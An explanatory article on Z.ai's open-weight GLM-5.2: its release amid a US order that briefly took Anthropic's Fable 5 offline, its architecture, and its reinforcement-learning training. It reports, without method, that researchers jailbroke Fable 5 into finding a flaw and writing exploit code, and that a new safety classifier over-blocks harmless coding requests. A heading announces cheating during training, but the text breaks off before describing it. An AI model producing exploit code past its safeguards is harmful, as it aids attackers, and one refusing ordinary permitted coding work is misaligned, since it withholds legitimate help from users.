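# GLM-5.2: Z.ai's open-weight model, its rise to the top of the open rankings and the dispute over what it showed

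## The release and the company behind it

GLM-5.2 is a large language model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released in June 2026. It has about 750 billion parameters, works only with text, and is meant mainly for programming and long jobs that it carries out with little supervision. Anyone may download it for free. Soon after its release, it ranked first among freely downloadable models on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

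The timing of the release drew almost as much attention as the model. On 12 June the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers twelve hours after the order arrived.

### What an open-weight model is

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Providers usually charge by the token. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. The blogger Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, counted 753 billion parameters in GLM-5.2, in files of 1.51 terabytes. Z.ai's page for the model family, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*,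 gives 744 billion. By either count, the model uses only about 40 billion of them for any one token.

GLM-5.2 has a context window of one million tokens, up from 200,000 in the previous version. The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. A window of that size matters most for agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps using tools such as a terminal or a code editor, because each command and its result take up room in the window. In Vending Bench 2, a test of such work, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. An earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5, finished with $4,432 in its account.

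GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on their own machines, if those machines are large enough. Z.ai can stop offering the download, but it cannot switch off copies that other people already have. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude models, are available only through their maker's service or a licensed host.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, which software developers have used for decades. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the material without paying Z.ai, provided that the copyright notice and licence text stay with every copy or substantial part. It has no restrictions by country, purpose or size of business. Z.ai supplies the material "as is", without warranty, and disclaims liability for its use, so a company that builds a product on GLM-5.2 has no claim on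 Z.ai if the product fails.

Z.ai has released the weights of GLM-5.2 under licence, and developers can also use slime, its framework for reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and receives a score). A technical report describes GLM-5. Z.ai has not released the training text, which for GLM-5 came to 28.5 trillion tokens, or the full training code. Outsiders can therefore run GLM-5.2, alter it and train it further, but they cannot rebuild it or check what went into it.

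Z.ai calls the model open-source. In the Hacker News forum thread *GLM 5.2 Is Out*, posted by the user aloknnikhil, one commenter asked whether "fully open" covered the data. Others pointed to Olmo, a model family from the research institute AllenAI, whose developers release the data and the whole training process, but conceded that it is less capable than several less open models. Releasing only the weights is common among strong models, and "open-weight" is the more exact term for this practice.

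### Z.ai and its models

Z.ai grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). Bamboo Works' *Knowledge Atlas Tech Joint (2513.HK)* dates the company's founding to 2019. Z.ai sells cloud access to its models, charging by subscription or by use, and builds customised systems on customers' premises.

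The press often calls Tang Jie, who announced GLM-5.2, the founder of Z.ai. But the investor site Alpha Spread lists Tang as one of several co-founders, with Zhang Peng as chief executive and Liu Debing as chairman. Tang is also listed last among the authors on the GLM-5 technical report, a position that often marks the senior researcher.

Z.ai is the brand the company uses abroad. The Chinese press calls it Zhipu, which is still part of the Chinese name at the head of its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. It is listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its shares began trading there on 8 January 2026 under the code 2513, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. Since January 2025 it has been on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence.

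GLM-5.2 belongs to a line of models whose growth in size came mainly with GLM-5. The earlier GLM-4.5 had 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and Z.ai trained it on 23 trillion tokens. After an intermediate GLM-4.7, Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Z.ai presented GLM-5 as a model for "agentic engineering", meaning software work that an agent completes largely by itself.

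The next two updates, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, kept that size. Z.ai said that earlier models made quick gains with familiar techniques and then stalled, however much time they had, while GLM-5.1 kept improving its work over hundreds of rounds and thousands of tool calls. GLM-5.2 added the longer context window and scored higher on programming tests. Z.ai reported that scores rose from 62.0 for GLM-5.1 to 81.0 for GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, but only from 58.4 to 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests software engineering. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which, as SemiAnalysis notes, keeps the same base model and owes all its gains to further training.

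### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on the Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

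A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *当Fable 5全球下架，GLM 5.2逼近Opus 4.8“意义重大”*, the financial journalist 赵颖 (Zhao Ying) writes, citing Bloomberg, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations and cited an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence bodies would use the models. Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreigner access, or face civil and criminal penalties. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

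Anthropic complied but objected on factual and procedural grounds. It understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted that done under a statute, by a transparent process and on technical grounds. It argued that the standard applied here would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

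Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, and in one case Fable 5 had both found a flaw and written code showing how to exploit it. The statement of 12 June had not mentioned this. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the order made very little capability unavailable. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial stake in the result.

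### Z.ai's reply

The letter arrived at 5:21 a.m. on 13 June, Beijing time, which is twelve hours ahead of Washington. By 2:39 that afternoon, TMTPost's *智谱：GLM-5.2将面向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* had reported Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.2 would open at 5:21 that evening to everyone on the GLM Coding Plan, the company's subscription for programmers. Z.ai would open the model to other companies' software and release the weights under the MIT licence the following week.

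Tang Jie opened his own post by calling "the sudden restriction of certain frontier models" deeply regrettable and saying that "Frontier intelligence must remain open-source, accessible, and buildable". He did not name Anthropic or the US government. His only comment on the timing was that the model would open "at this special moment".

The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) interpreted the 5:21 launch time as a deliberate answer to the letter. Tang's post does not explain the phrase, so this is an inference, but it is a good one. Anthropic had already published the time it received the letter, so Z.ai could have known it, and companies rarely choose such an unusual launch time by accident.

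The model itself can hardly have been a reply to the order. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026), reported that Z.ai had begun a trial with some Coding Plan users a couple of days earlier, and a model of this size can't be trained overnight. The order may have affected the timing of the launch, and it clearly affected the wording.

The launch of 13 June also fell well short of its headline, "GLM-5.2 is Fully Open". The Context found no benchmark scores and no description of the model's design, and the link to the official blog led to an error page. The newest Z.ai weights on Hugging Face, the site where developers publish models, were still those of GLM-5.1. For the moment, subscribers could use GLM-5.2 only through Z.ai's servers and only for as long as Z.ai kept them running, just as Anthropic's customers had depended on Anthropic's servers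 for Fable 5.

Z.ai released the weights and its benchmark results on 16 June. Some Chinese reports give the date as the 17th, including Yicai's *智谱GLM-5.2上线并开源* (2026), which was published shortly after nine that morning in Beijing, when it was still the evening of the 16th in the United States. Yicai also reported that Z.ai described the licence as having no regional limits. Willison wrote on 17 June that nine companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts.

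Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on its subscription service one day after the US restriction, and released the open weights, which no government could recall, four days after the restriction. Accounts of the episode often confuse the two dates. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives the subscription date as the date of the model's release.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* went further and called GLM-5.2 the most capable model that many users outside the United States could legally reach. Anthropic's statement makes this doubtful for most of them, because Opus 4.8 remained on sale and, by Z.ai's own figures, beat GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 85.0 to 81.0. The description fits at most the users whom Anthropic and OpenAI were not already serving.

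### How Fable 5 came back

The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department's letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, which Lutnick confirmed publicly (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after it had gone offline. By then, GLM-5.2's weights had been available for fifteen days.

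Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said that it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead, and the user is notified. The classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Until 7 July, users on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that, they had to pay for it with separate credits.

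Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It said it would report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Each jailbreak would be scored on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it serves, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. Anthropic described these commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work with the government and partly new proposals, and did not call them conditions for lifting the order.

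## How the model is built

GLM-5.2 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a long stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. Z.ai published the weights with a configuration file that gives the size of every part, so outsiders can count the parameters and estimate how much computing each token takes. *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, a reference page from the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, reproduces the file's main entries.

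GLM-5.2 keeps most of GLM-5's design. Its main additions make very long contexts cheaper to process and speed up the writing of answers.

### One token's path through the network

The model has a vocabulary of 154,880 tokens and stores a vector, a list of 6,144 numbers, for each one. When a token comes in, the model looks up its vector and sends it through 78 layers. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, which lets the model connect a variable in a program with the line that defined it. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately from the others. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

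In the first three layers, the feed-forward part is a single network that every token uses. Each of the other 75 layers has a mixture of experts, made up of 257 smaller networks. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. A small router scores the other 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then weights the outputs of those eight by their scores and adds them to the shared expert's output. NVIDIA's *GLM-5, GLM-5.1, and GLM-5.2* and *LongStraw* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adapting the model for training on very long texts, both describe this layout.

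The router chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so each token passes through 600 of the 19,200 routed experts in total. This lets developers give a model far more parameters without a matching rise in the computation per token. It doesn't save memory, though, because the router may choose any expert for the next token.

### Counting the parameters

Each expert consists of three matrices, or tables of parameters. The first two each turn the 6,144 numbers into 2,048. The layer multiplies the two results together number by number, and the third matrix turns the product back into 6,144 numbers. Each matrix has 12.6 million entries, so an expert has 37.7 million parameters. With 257 experts in each of 75 layers, the experts have 727.6 billion parameters in total, or 98% of the main network.

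The attention part of a layer is small by comparison, with 165 million parameters. About 46 million of these produce the queries, which determine what each token draws from earlier ones. Another 18 million compress and restore the information that the model keeps about each token, and 101 million combine the results into a vector of the original width. The table adds up all the parts, in billions of parameters.

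| Part of the model | Total | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (75 layers × 256) | 724.8 | 22.6 |
| Shared experts (75 layers × 1) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Attention (78 layers) | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Feed-forward networks of the first 3 layers | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Vocabulary vectors, input and output | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Routers and indexers | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Main network** | **743.4** | **40.3** |
| Extra prediction layer | 10.0 | – |
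| **Everything in the download** | **753.3** | – |

The right-hand column breaks down the 40 billion active parameters. Experts account for about 25 billion of them and attention for 13 billion. Attention makes up less than 2% of the whole model's parameters but almost a third of those active for each token, because every token uses all of the attention parameters.

The table also shows why Z.ai advertises 744 billion parameters while Willison counted 753 billion. Z.ai's figure covers only the main network, but the download also includes an extra layer that helps the model draft several tokens ahead. This layer has its own 257 experts, its own attention part and a matrix that joins its two inputs, which together have 9.95 billion parameters. With the small scaling and balancing terms that the table leaves out, the full download has 753,329,940,480 parameters, exactly the number SemiAnalysis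 reports for the published files.

The main network of GLM-5.2 has 743 billion parameters, rounded to the nearest billion. The advertised figure fits GLM-5 slightly better, because that model has an indexer, a small component described below, in all 78 layers. GLM-5.2 has indexers in only 21 layers, and adding them to the other 57 would add about half a billion parameters. Z.ai seems to have carried the older number over. Its technical report *GLM-5* (2026) also mentions 80 layers, two more than the main network has in the published configuration.

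### Sparse attention

In ordinary attention, the model computes a query for the current token and compares it with a key for each earlier token. Each earlier token also has a value, a second list of numbers, which contributes more to the result the better the key matches the query. Each layer of GLM-5.2 does this in 64 parallel units called heads, and each head can pick up a different kind of connection. If the model compared every token with all earlier ones, the millionth token would need a million comparisons per head and layer. The total work would grow with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long would take a hundred times the work.

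GLM-5.2 avoids most of these comparisons with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, or DSA, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). (NVIDIA's pages expand the abbreviation in two other ways, but the D stands for DeepSeek.) DSA first runs a small component, the "lightning indexer", over all earlier tokens. The indexer gives each earlier token *s* a score for its relevance to the current token *t*:

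score(*t*, *s*) = Σⱼ *w*(*t*, *j*) × ReLU( *q*(*t*, *j*) · *k*(*s*) )

Here *q*(*t*, *j*) is a short query from the indexer's head *j*, and *k*(*s*) is a short key for the earlier token. The dot product measures how well they match, ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and the weight *w* sets how much each head counts for this token. In GLM-5.2 the indexer has 32 heads, and its queries and keys are 128 numbers long. The main attention uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is about 0.2% of the text at a million tokens of context.

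The main attention now takes the same amount of computation whether the context holds ten thousand tokens or a million. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its computation grows with the length of the context. But it needs only about 8,192 operations (2 × 32 × 128) for each earlier token, while full attention in GLM-5.2 would need at least 65,536. *DeepSeek-V3.2* notes that the indexer can also run on 8-bit numbers, which modern chips process faster.

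Z.ai first trained GLM-5 with full attention and then converted it to sparse attention, as DeepSeek had done. For 1,000 steps it trained the indexers to predict where full attention put its weight. It then switched the selection on and trained the whole model for another 20 billion tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 943.7 billion. *GLM-5* compares the base model before and after the conversion on four tests with contexts of 128,000 tokens. One score stayed at 100, two rose (from 95.5 to 97.0 and from 79.7 to 86.0), and the score on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, fell from 66.3 to 63.0.

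DSA can lose information, although the report calls it "lossless by construction". A token that the indexer leaves out contributes nothing to that layer's attention, so if the indexer misses something important, the information is lost there. The results indicate that the losses are small and that alternatives that use less compute do worse. Z.ai tried limiting every second layer of an older 9-billion-parameter model to a window of nearby tokens. Even after further training, the model's score on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, fell by 30 points at 128,000 tokens. With DSA, another small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, lost only 0.35 points at that length.

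To make the longer context window possible, Z.ai also changed how GLM-5.2 encodes positions. The model marks a token's place in the text by rotating pairs of numbers in its queries and keys, and one constant sets the speed of the rotations. Z.ai raised that constant from 1 million to 8 million, which slows the rotations and keeps positions distinguishable over longer distances.

### IndexShare and the claimed 2.9-fold saving

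At a million tokens, even a lightweight indexer takes a lot of compute when every layer has its own. IndexShare reduces the number of indexers by having one pick 2,048 tokens for its own layer and the next three. The machine-learning author Raschka stresses that the layers share only this selection. Each still computes its own queries, its own weights for the selected tokens and its own output.

The pattern has a few exceptions near the start of the stack. Zhou and colleagues count 21 layers with an indexer and 57 without, so IndexShare removes 73% of the indexer's work.

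Z.ai claims on its page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* that this cuts computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of one million tokens. Rough arithmetic gives a similar figure. At that length, one indexer needs about 8.2 billion operations per token. Running it in 78 layers takes 639 billion operations, and running it in 21 layers takes 172 billion. The rest of the model needs about 103 billion in either case, of which 81 billion are for the active parameters (one multiplication and one addition each) and 22 billion are for the main attention over the selected tokens. The next table gives the results for three context lengths, in billions of operations per token.

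| Tokens of context | Indexers in 78 layers | Indexers in 21 layers | Everything else | Total falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 2 | 103 | 1.04 |
| 200,000 | 128 | 34 | 103 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 639 | 172 | 103 | 2.7 |

Using the exact window of 1,048,576 tokens and leaving the main attention out of the count gives a factor of 2.9. Z.ai's figure is therefore correct as a count of operations, but only for tokens near the end of a full window. At 10,000 tokens, enough for an ordinary chat, IndexShare saves almost no computation. Even in a prompt of a million tokens, the average token has only half a million before it, so the factor over the whole prompt is a little more than 2.

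### Does sharing the selection hurt the model?

Sharing works only if neighbouring layers need roughly the same tokens. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and Z.ai that appeared three months before GLM-5.2, found that adjacent layers shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens. The researchers then removed indexers from a 30-billion-parameter model and from GLM-5 and tested the effect.

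Which indexers the researchers removed mattered a great deal. When they kept every fourth indexer in GLM-5 without retraining the model, its average on five long-context tests fell from 78.4 to 72.7. Most of the drop came from GraphWalks, which requires a model to follow links through a large network given as text. The score on that test fell from 92.7 to 74.9. The researchers then started again with all the indexers and repeatedly removed the one whose loss least impaired the model's predictions on sample text. When a quarter of the indexers remained, GLM-5 averaged 78.0, almost matching the original.

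GLM-5.2 uses the regular pattern, which did badly in that test, but Z.ai trained the model with it, starting in the middle phase of training, on sequences of 128,000 tokens. Bai and colleagues had tried this on the 30-billion-parameter model. An indexer normally learns to imitate the attention of its own layer, but they trained each remaining indexer to imitate all the layers it served, by minimising the average of the differences between its scores and each layer's attention. They prove that this pushes the indexer in exactly the same direction as training it on the average of those layers' attention, so it learns a selection that is a compromise between them. After this training, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 50.6 on long-context tests with the regular pattern and a quarter of the indexers, against 51.0 with all of them.

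A later experiment suggests that one indexer for four layers is a fairly cautious choice. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested index reuse on GLM-5 and reported margins of error. None of three long-context benchmarks showed a clear loss with a quarter or an eighth of the indexers. With a sixteenth, the RULER score fell by 61 points. Extra training for the remaining indexers reduced that loss to about 7 points.

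These experiments used GLM-5 and a smaller model, so they are only indirect evidence about GLM-5.2. Raschka also points out that, with this method, a layer without an indexer cannot pick a token that has become relevant only since the last selection. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by letting layers share compressed information about the tokens while each layer still makes its own selection. On DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, these selections captured up to 3.28 percentage points more of the full model's attention. But scores on RULER and LongBench, another long-context test, stayed close to those of ordinary DSA, which differs little from index reuse at this ratio. The better selections may therefore matter little in practice.

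According to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also lets some layers reuse earlier selections, and GLM-5.3 keeps IndexShare unchanged. Raschka lists Tencent's Hy4 as another model that uses IndexShare.

### Why the speed and memory gains are smaller

A 2.9-fold cut in operations makes GLM-5.2 less than 2.9 times as fast. The indexer's operations are the least demanding in the model. Bai and colleagues estimate that they use about a tenth of the computing resources of the main attention's operations, so removing them saves proportionally less time. The chips also spend time on work that IndexShare doesn't reduce, such as fetching the experts' parameters from memory and passing data between chips.

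The timings in *IndexCache* give a better idea of the real speedup. The researchers ran the 30-billion-parameter model on a server with NVIDIA H100 chips and kept a quarter of the indexers. With a 200,000-token prompt, the time before the first word of the answer fell from 19.5 to 10.7 seconds, a speedup of 1.82. The model then wrote 86 tokens a second instead of 58, a speedup of 1.48. With 10,000 tokens, the wait fell only from 0.57 to 0.45 seconds. For GLM-5, they report a speedup of at least 1.3 in both reading the prompt and writing the answer for contexts beyond 100,000 tokens. GLM-5.2 should gain more near a million tokens, where the indexers account for most of the computation, but 1.3 is a safer guide to everyday use than 2.9.

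IndexShare saves even less memory. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, a model caches the keys and values of all earlier tokens. GLM-5.2 compresses them with a technique called multi-head latent attention. Instead of 32,768 numbers per token and layer (a key and a value for each of 64 heads), it stores 576, from which it can reconstruct what it needs. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 90 kilobytes per token over 78 layers, and 94 gigabytes for a full window.

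IndexShare doesn't shrink this cache, because any layer may still need any earlier token. It reduces only the memory used by the indexers' keys, from about 21 to 6 gigabytes at full length. This cuts the total by 13%, from 115 to 100 gigabytes. Storing the cache as 8-bit numbers would save much more.

At these lengths, memory becomes the main obstacle. Zhou and colleagues ran a complete training step on GLM-5.2 with two million positions, twice its normal window, using 32 NVIDIA H20 chips. They did this by moving the prompt's cache to the servers' ordinary memory and bringing it back one layer at a time. The experiment shows that such a run is possible, but it doesn't show that the model understands texts of that length.

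### Drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally has to run its entire network for each token it writes. Much of the time for each run goes into loading parameters from memory, and the chips could process several tokens in the same pass with little extra delay. But the model cannot start on the next token until it has generated the current one.

Speculative decoding gets round this with a small, fast model that drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks the whole draft in one pass. It accepts the tokens up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one and discards the rest. If the draft is good, one pass of the large model yields several tokens.

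The checking rule gives each token the same probability as if the large model had written everything itself. If the large model gives a drafted token a higher probability than the draft model does, the rule always accepts it. Otherwise, the chance of acceptance is the large model's probability divided by the draft model's. Suppose the draft model gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, while the large model gives each 50%. The rule accepts "dog" every time and "cat" five times out of seven. The rejected "cat" drafts make up 20% of all cases and are replaced with "dog", which brings both words to 50%.

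In this example, the large model accepts 80% of the draft tokens. *TVP* (2026) explains that this share always equals one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The large model therefore accepts more tokens when the draft model's probabilities are closer to its own.

GLM-5.2 uses its extra prediction layer, which has 10 billion parameters, as a built-in draft model. It runs the layer repeatedly to draft one token after another. DeepSeek trained such a layer in DeepSeek-V3 to predict only one step ahead but used it for two, which made the later guesses less accurate. For GLM-5, Z.ai trained the layer on three successive steps, using the same parameters for each. With four drafting steps on Z.ai's private set of prompts, GLM-5's average acceptance length was 2.76 tokens, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2,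 according to *GLM-5*.

Z.ai made further changes for GLM-5.2 and measured the acceptance length after adding each one. SemiAnalysis reproduces the results from Z.ai's blog:

| Version of the prediction layer | Average acceptance length |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.56 |
| + IndexShare and shared cache | 5.10 |
| + rejection sampling | 5.29 |
| + training on total variation distance | 5.47 |

With the change in the second row, the layer selects its 2,048 tokens only for the first draft token and reuses the selection and the cache for the rest. Rejection sampling is the checking rule described above. The final change trains the prediction layer directly to reduce the distance that determines how many draft tokens are accepted. Together, the changes lengthen the accepted text by 20%.

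More than half of the gain came with the first change, but Raschka warns against crediting it to IndexShare. Z.ai introduced IndexShare together with the shared cache and added each later change on top of the earlier ones, so the separate effect of each is unknown. The baseline of 4.56 is far above the 2.76 reported for GLM-5. This suggests different test conditions, so the two figures shouldn't be read as progress from one model to the next.

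A longer acceptance length speeds up writing, but by a smaller percentage than the length itself increases. If the figures count every token that a round produces, the large model needs 17% fewer passes for the same text. *REAL Loss* (2026) describes acceptance length as only a proxy for speed, valid when the set-up for checking drafts stays the same. Drafting also takes time, and in a mixture of experts, each extra token in a draft may use different experts, whose parameters the chips then have to load. Drafting works better on predictable text, such as routine code, than on an unusual argument.

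### Size and memory needs

Z.ai distributes the full version of GLM-5.2 at two bytes per parameter, which accounts for the 1.51 terabytes Willison reported. The model is split into 282 files on Hugging Face, most of them about 5.4 gigabytes. No single AI chip has nearly enough memory to hold it, and a server with eight H200s, a common data-centre chip, has only 1.13 terabytes.

For this reason, Z.ai also offers *GLM-5.2-FP8*, an 8-bit version that needs about half the space. A deployment guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, makes this version the default. The guide lists a minimum of 893 gigabytes of chip memory and recommends one server with eight H200 or H20 chips of 141 gigabytes each. After loading roughly 750 gigabytes of parameters, such a server has about 375 gigabytes left. That is enough for at most three conversations of the full million tokens if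 the cache uses two bytes per number. The server can handle many more short conversations, which is one reason hosts may offer less than the full window.

NVIDIA has made an even smaller version, which stores the routed experts in a 4-bit format and leaves the rest of the model at higher precision. Because the experts hold nearly all the parameters, this cuts the download to 433 gigabytes, according to NVIDIA's software catalogue. The vLLM guide lists a minimum of 558 gigabytes of memory for this version. That is far more than a normal desktop computer has, so most people will use the model on someone else's machines, and what they pay will depend largely on how busy the host keeps those machines.

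GLM-5.2 accepts and produces only text, as NVIDIA's model card confirms. This matters little for much of a programming agent's work, because code, error messages and terminal output are all text. But the model cannot use a screenshot to check whether a web page displays correctly, or read a chart or a scanned document, unless another program first turns the image into words.

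## How it was trained for long tasks, and the cheating that appeared

Z.ai has published a full technical report only for GLM-5, and its page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* cites that report for the whole series. Information about GLM-5.2's own training comes mainly from Z.ai's release announcement and two papers on reinforcement learning, whose lead authors did the work as interns at Z.ai.

### The stages of training

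GLM-5's 28.5 trillion training tokens cover two stages. In pre-training, the model learned to predict about 27 trillion tokens of text, with an early emphasis on code and reasoning. In mid-training, Z.ai used progressively longer sequences, starting with 1 trillion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000, then 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at 200,000. Much of the mid-training material resembled an agent's work. Z.ai combined software project files with about 10 million pairs of reported issues and the code changes that addressed them. In the later steps, it also raised the share of long documents and synthetic records of agents at work.

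Z.ai then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good examples. Z.ai left agents' mistakes in these examples but didn't train the model to reproduce them, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

Z.ai then used reinforcement learning in three rounds, for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. For the reasoning round, it chose problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 could solve. The agent round used more than 10,000 programming tasks from real projects in nine languages, thousands of command-line tasks, and search questions that need evidence from several web pages. The table compares what Z.ai and its researchers have disclosed about the two models.

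| Stage | GLM-5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 27 trillion tokens | No separate figure |
| Mid-training | 1.55 trillion tokens, sequences of up to 200,000 | IndexShare from the 128,000-token step, window of 1 million |
| Reinforcement learning for agents | Compares a group of runs on the same task | Judges single runs with a critic, and trains on compacted runs |
| Distillation | From the model's own earlier stages | From more than ten expert models |

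### Why long tasks strain group-wise training

In reinforcement learning, an automatic check often scores each run as a pass or a fail. Training then makes the choices in successful runs more likely. The size of that increase should depend on how hard the task is, because a pass on an easy task teaches the model little.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) handles this by running the same prompt several times. Each run's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the rewards. A positive advantage makes the run's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Z.ai trained GLM-5's reasoning this way, in groups of 32 runs, and used a similar group average for agent tasks.

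On long tasks, some runs take far longer than others, and GRPO can't use a group until its slowest run has finished. Meanwhile, training on other tasks keeps changing the model, so the quick runs come from an outdated version by the time GRPO uses them. Runs can also fail because the test environment crashes. When this happened during GLM-5's training, Z.ai replaced the failed run with a copy of a valid one. If half or fewer of the group's runs were valid, it discarded the whole group.

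Compaction, which lets a model continue a task that outgrows its context window, makes the comparison harder still. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. When little room is left, the model summarizes the goal, the work so far, unresolved errors and likely next steps, then continues from that summary and its last two turns. So one run becomes several traces, some for the work and some for the summaries.

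The quality of the summaries affects how well the agent performs. Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The score on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They therefore trained the model to write summaries as well. The summaries are not scored separately, and each one is rewarded if the whole task succeeds.

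### A small example

Suppose one prompt leads to three runs, and count only the tokens that the model writes itself:

| Run | Traces, in tokens (summaries in italics) | Total tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 20,000 | Pass (1) |
| B | 20,000, *1,000*, 9,000 | 30,000 | Pass (1) |
| C | 20,000, *1,000*, 20,000, *1,000*, 8,000 | 50,000 | Fail (0) |

The average reward is 2/3 if each run counts once, and 4/9 if each of the nine traces counts once. Run A's advantage before scaling is therefore either 0.33 or 0.56, although run A performed the same in both cases. Neither average is a fair baseline for the last trace of run C, because that trace starts from a summary that the other runs never had.

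The traces also need weights. If each trace counts equally, run C has five times the influence of run A, and the three summaries get a third of the total weight even though they contain only 3% of the tokens. Li and colleagues average over tokens instead, which cuts the summaries' share to 3%. Run C still counts for more than run A, but only because it contains more text.

GLM-5.2's training replaced the group average with a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the context at each token. The critic is part of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that also limits how far one update can shift the model. With a critic, each token gets its own advantage, roughly the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. If the critic still predicted a 70% chance of success at the end of the first trace of run C, which failed, that trace's last token gets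 an advantage of −0.7. A token that the model wrote after the prediction had fallen to 10% gets about −0.1.

One correction remains. Training handles the traces separately and places the final reward at the end of each, as if the first trace of run C had led straight to the failure. In fact, the model wrote another 30,000 tokens before the run ended. Li and colleagues therefore scale the advantage down:

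corrected advantage = (*γλ*)ᴺ × advantage within the trace

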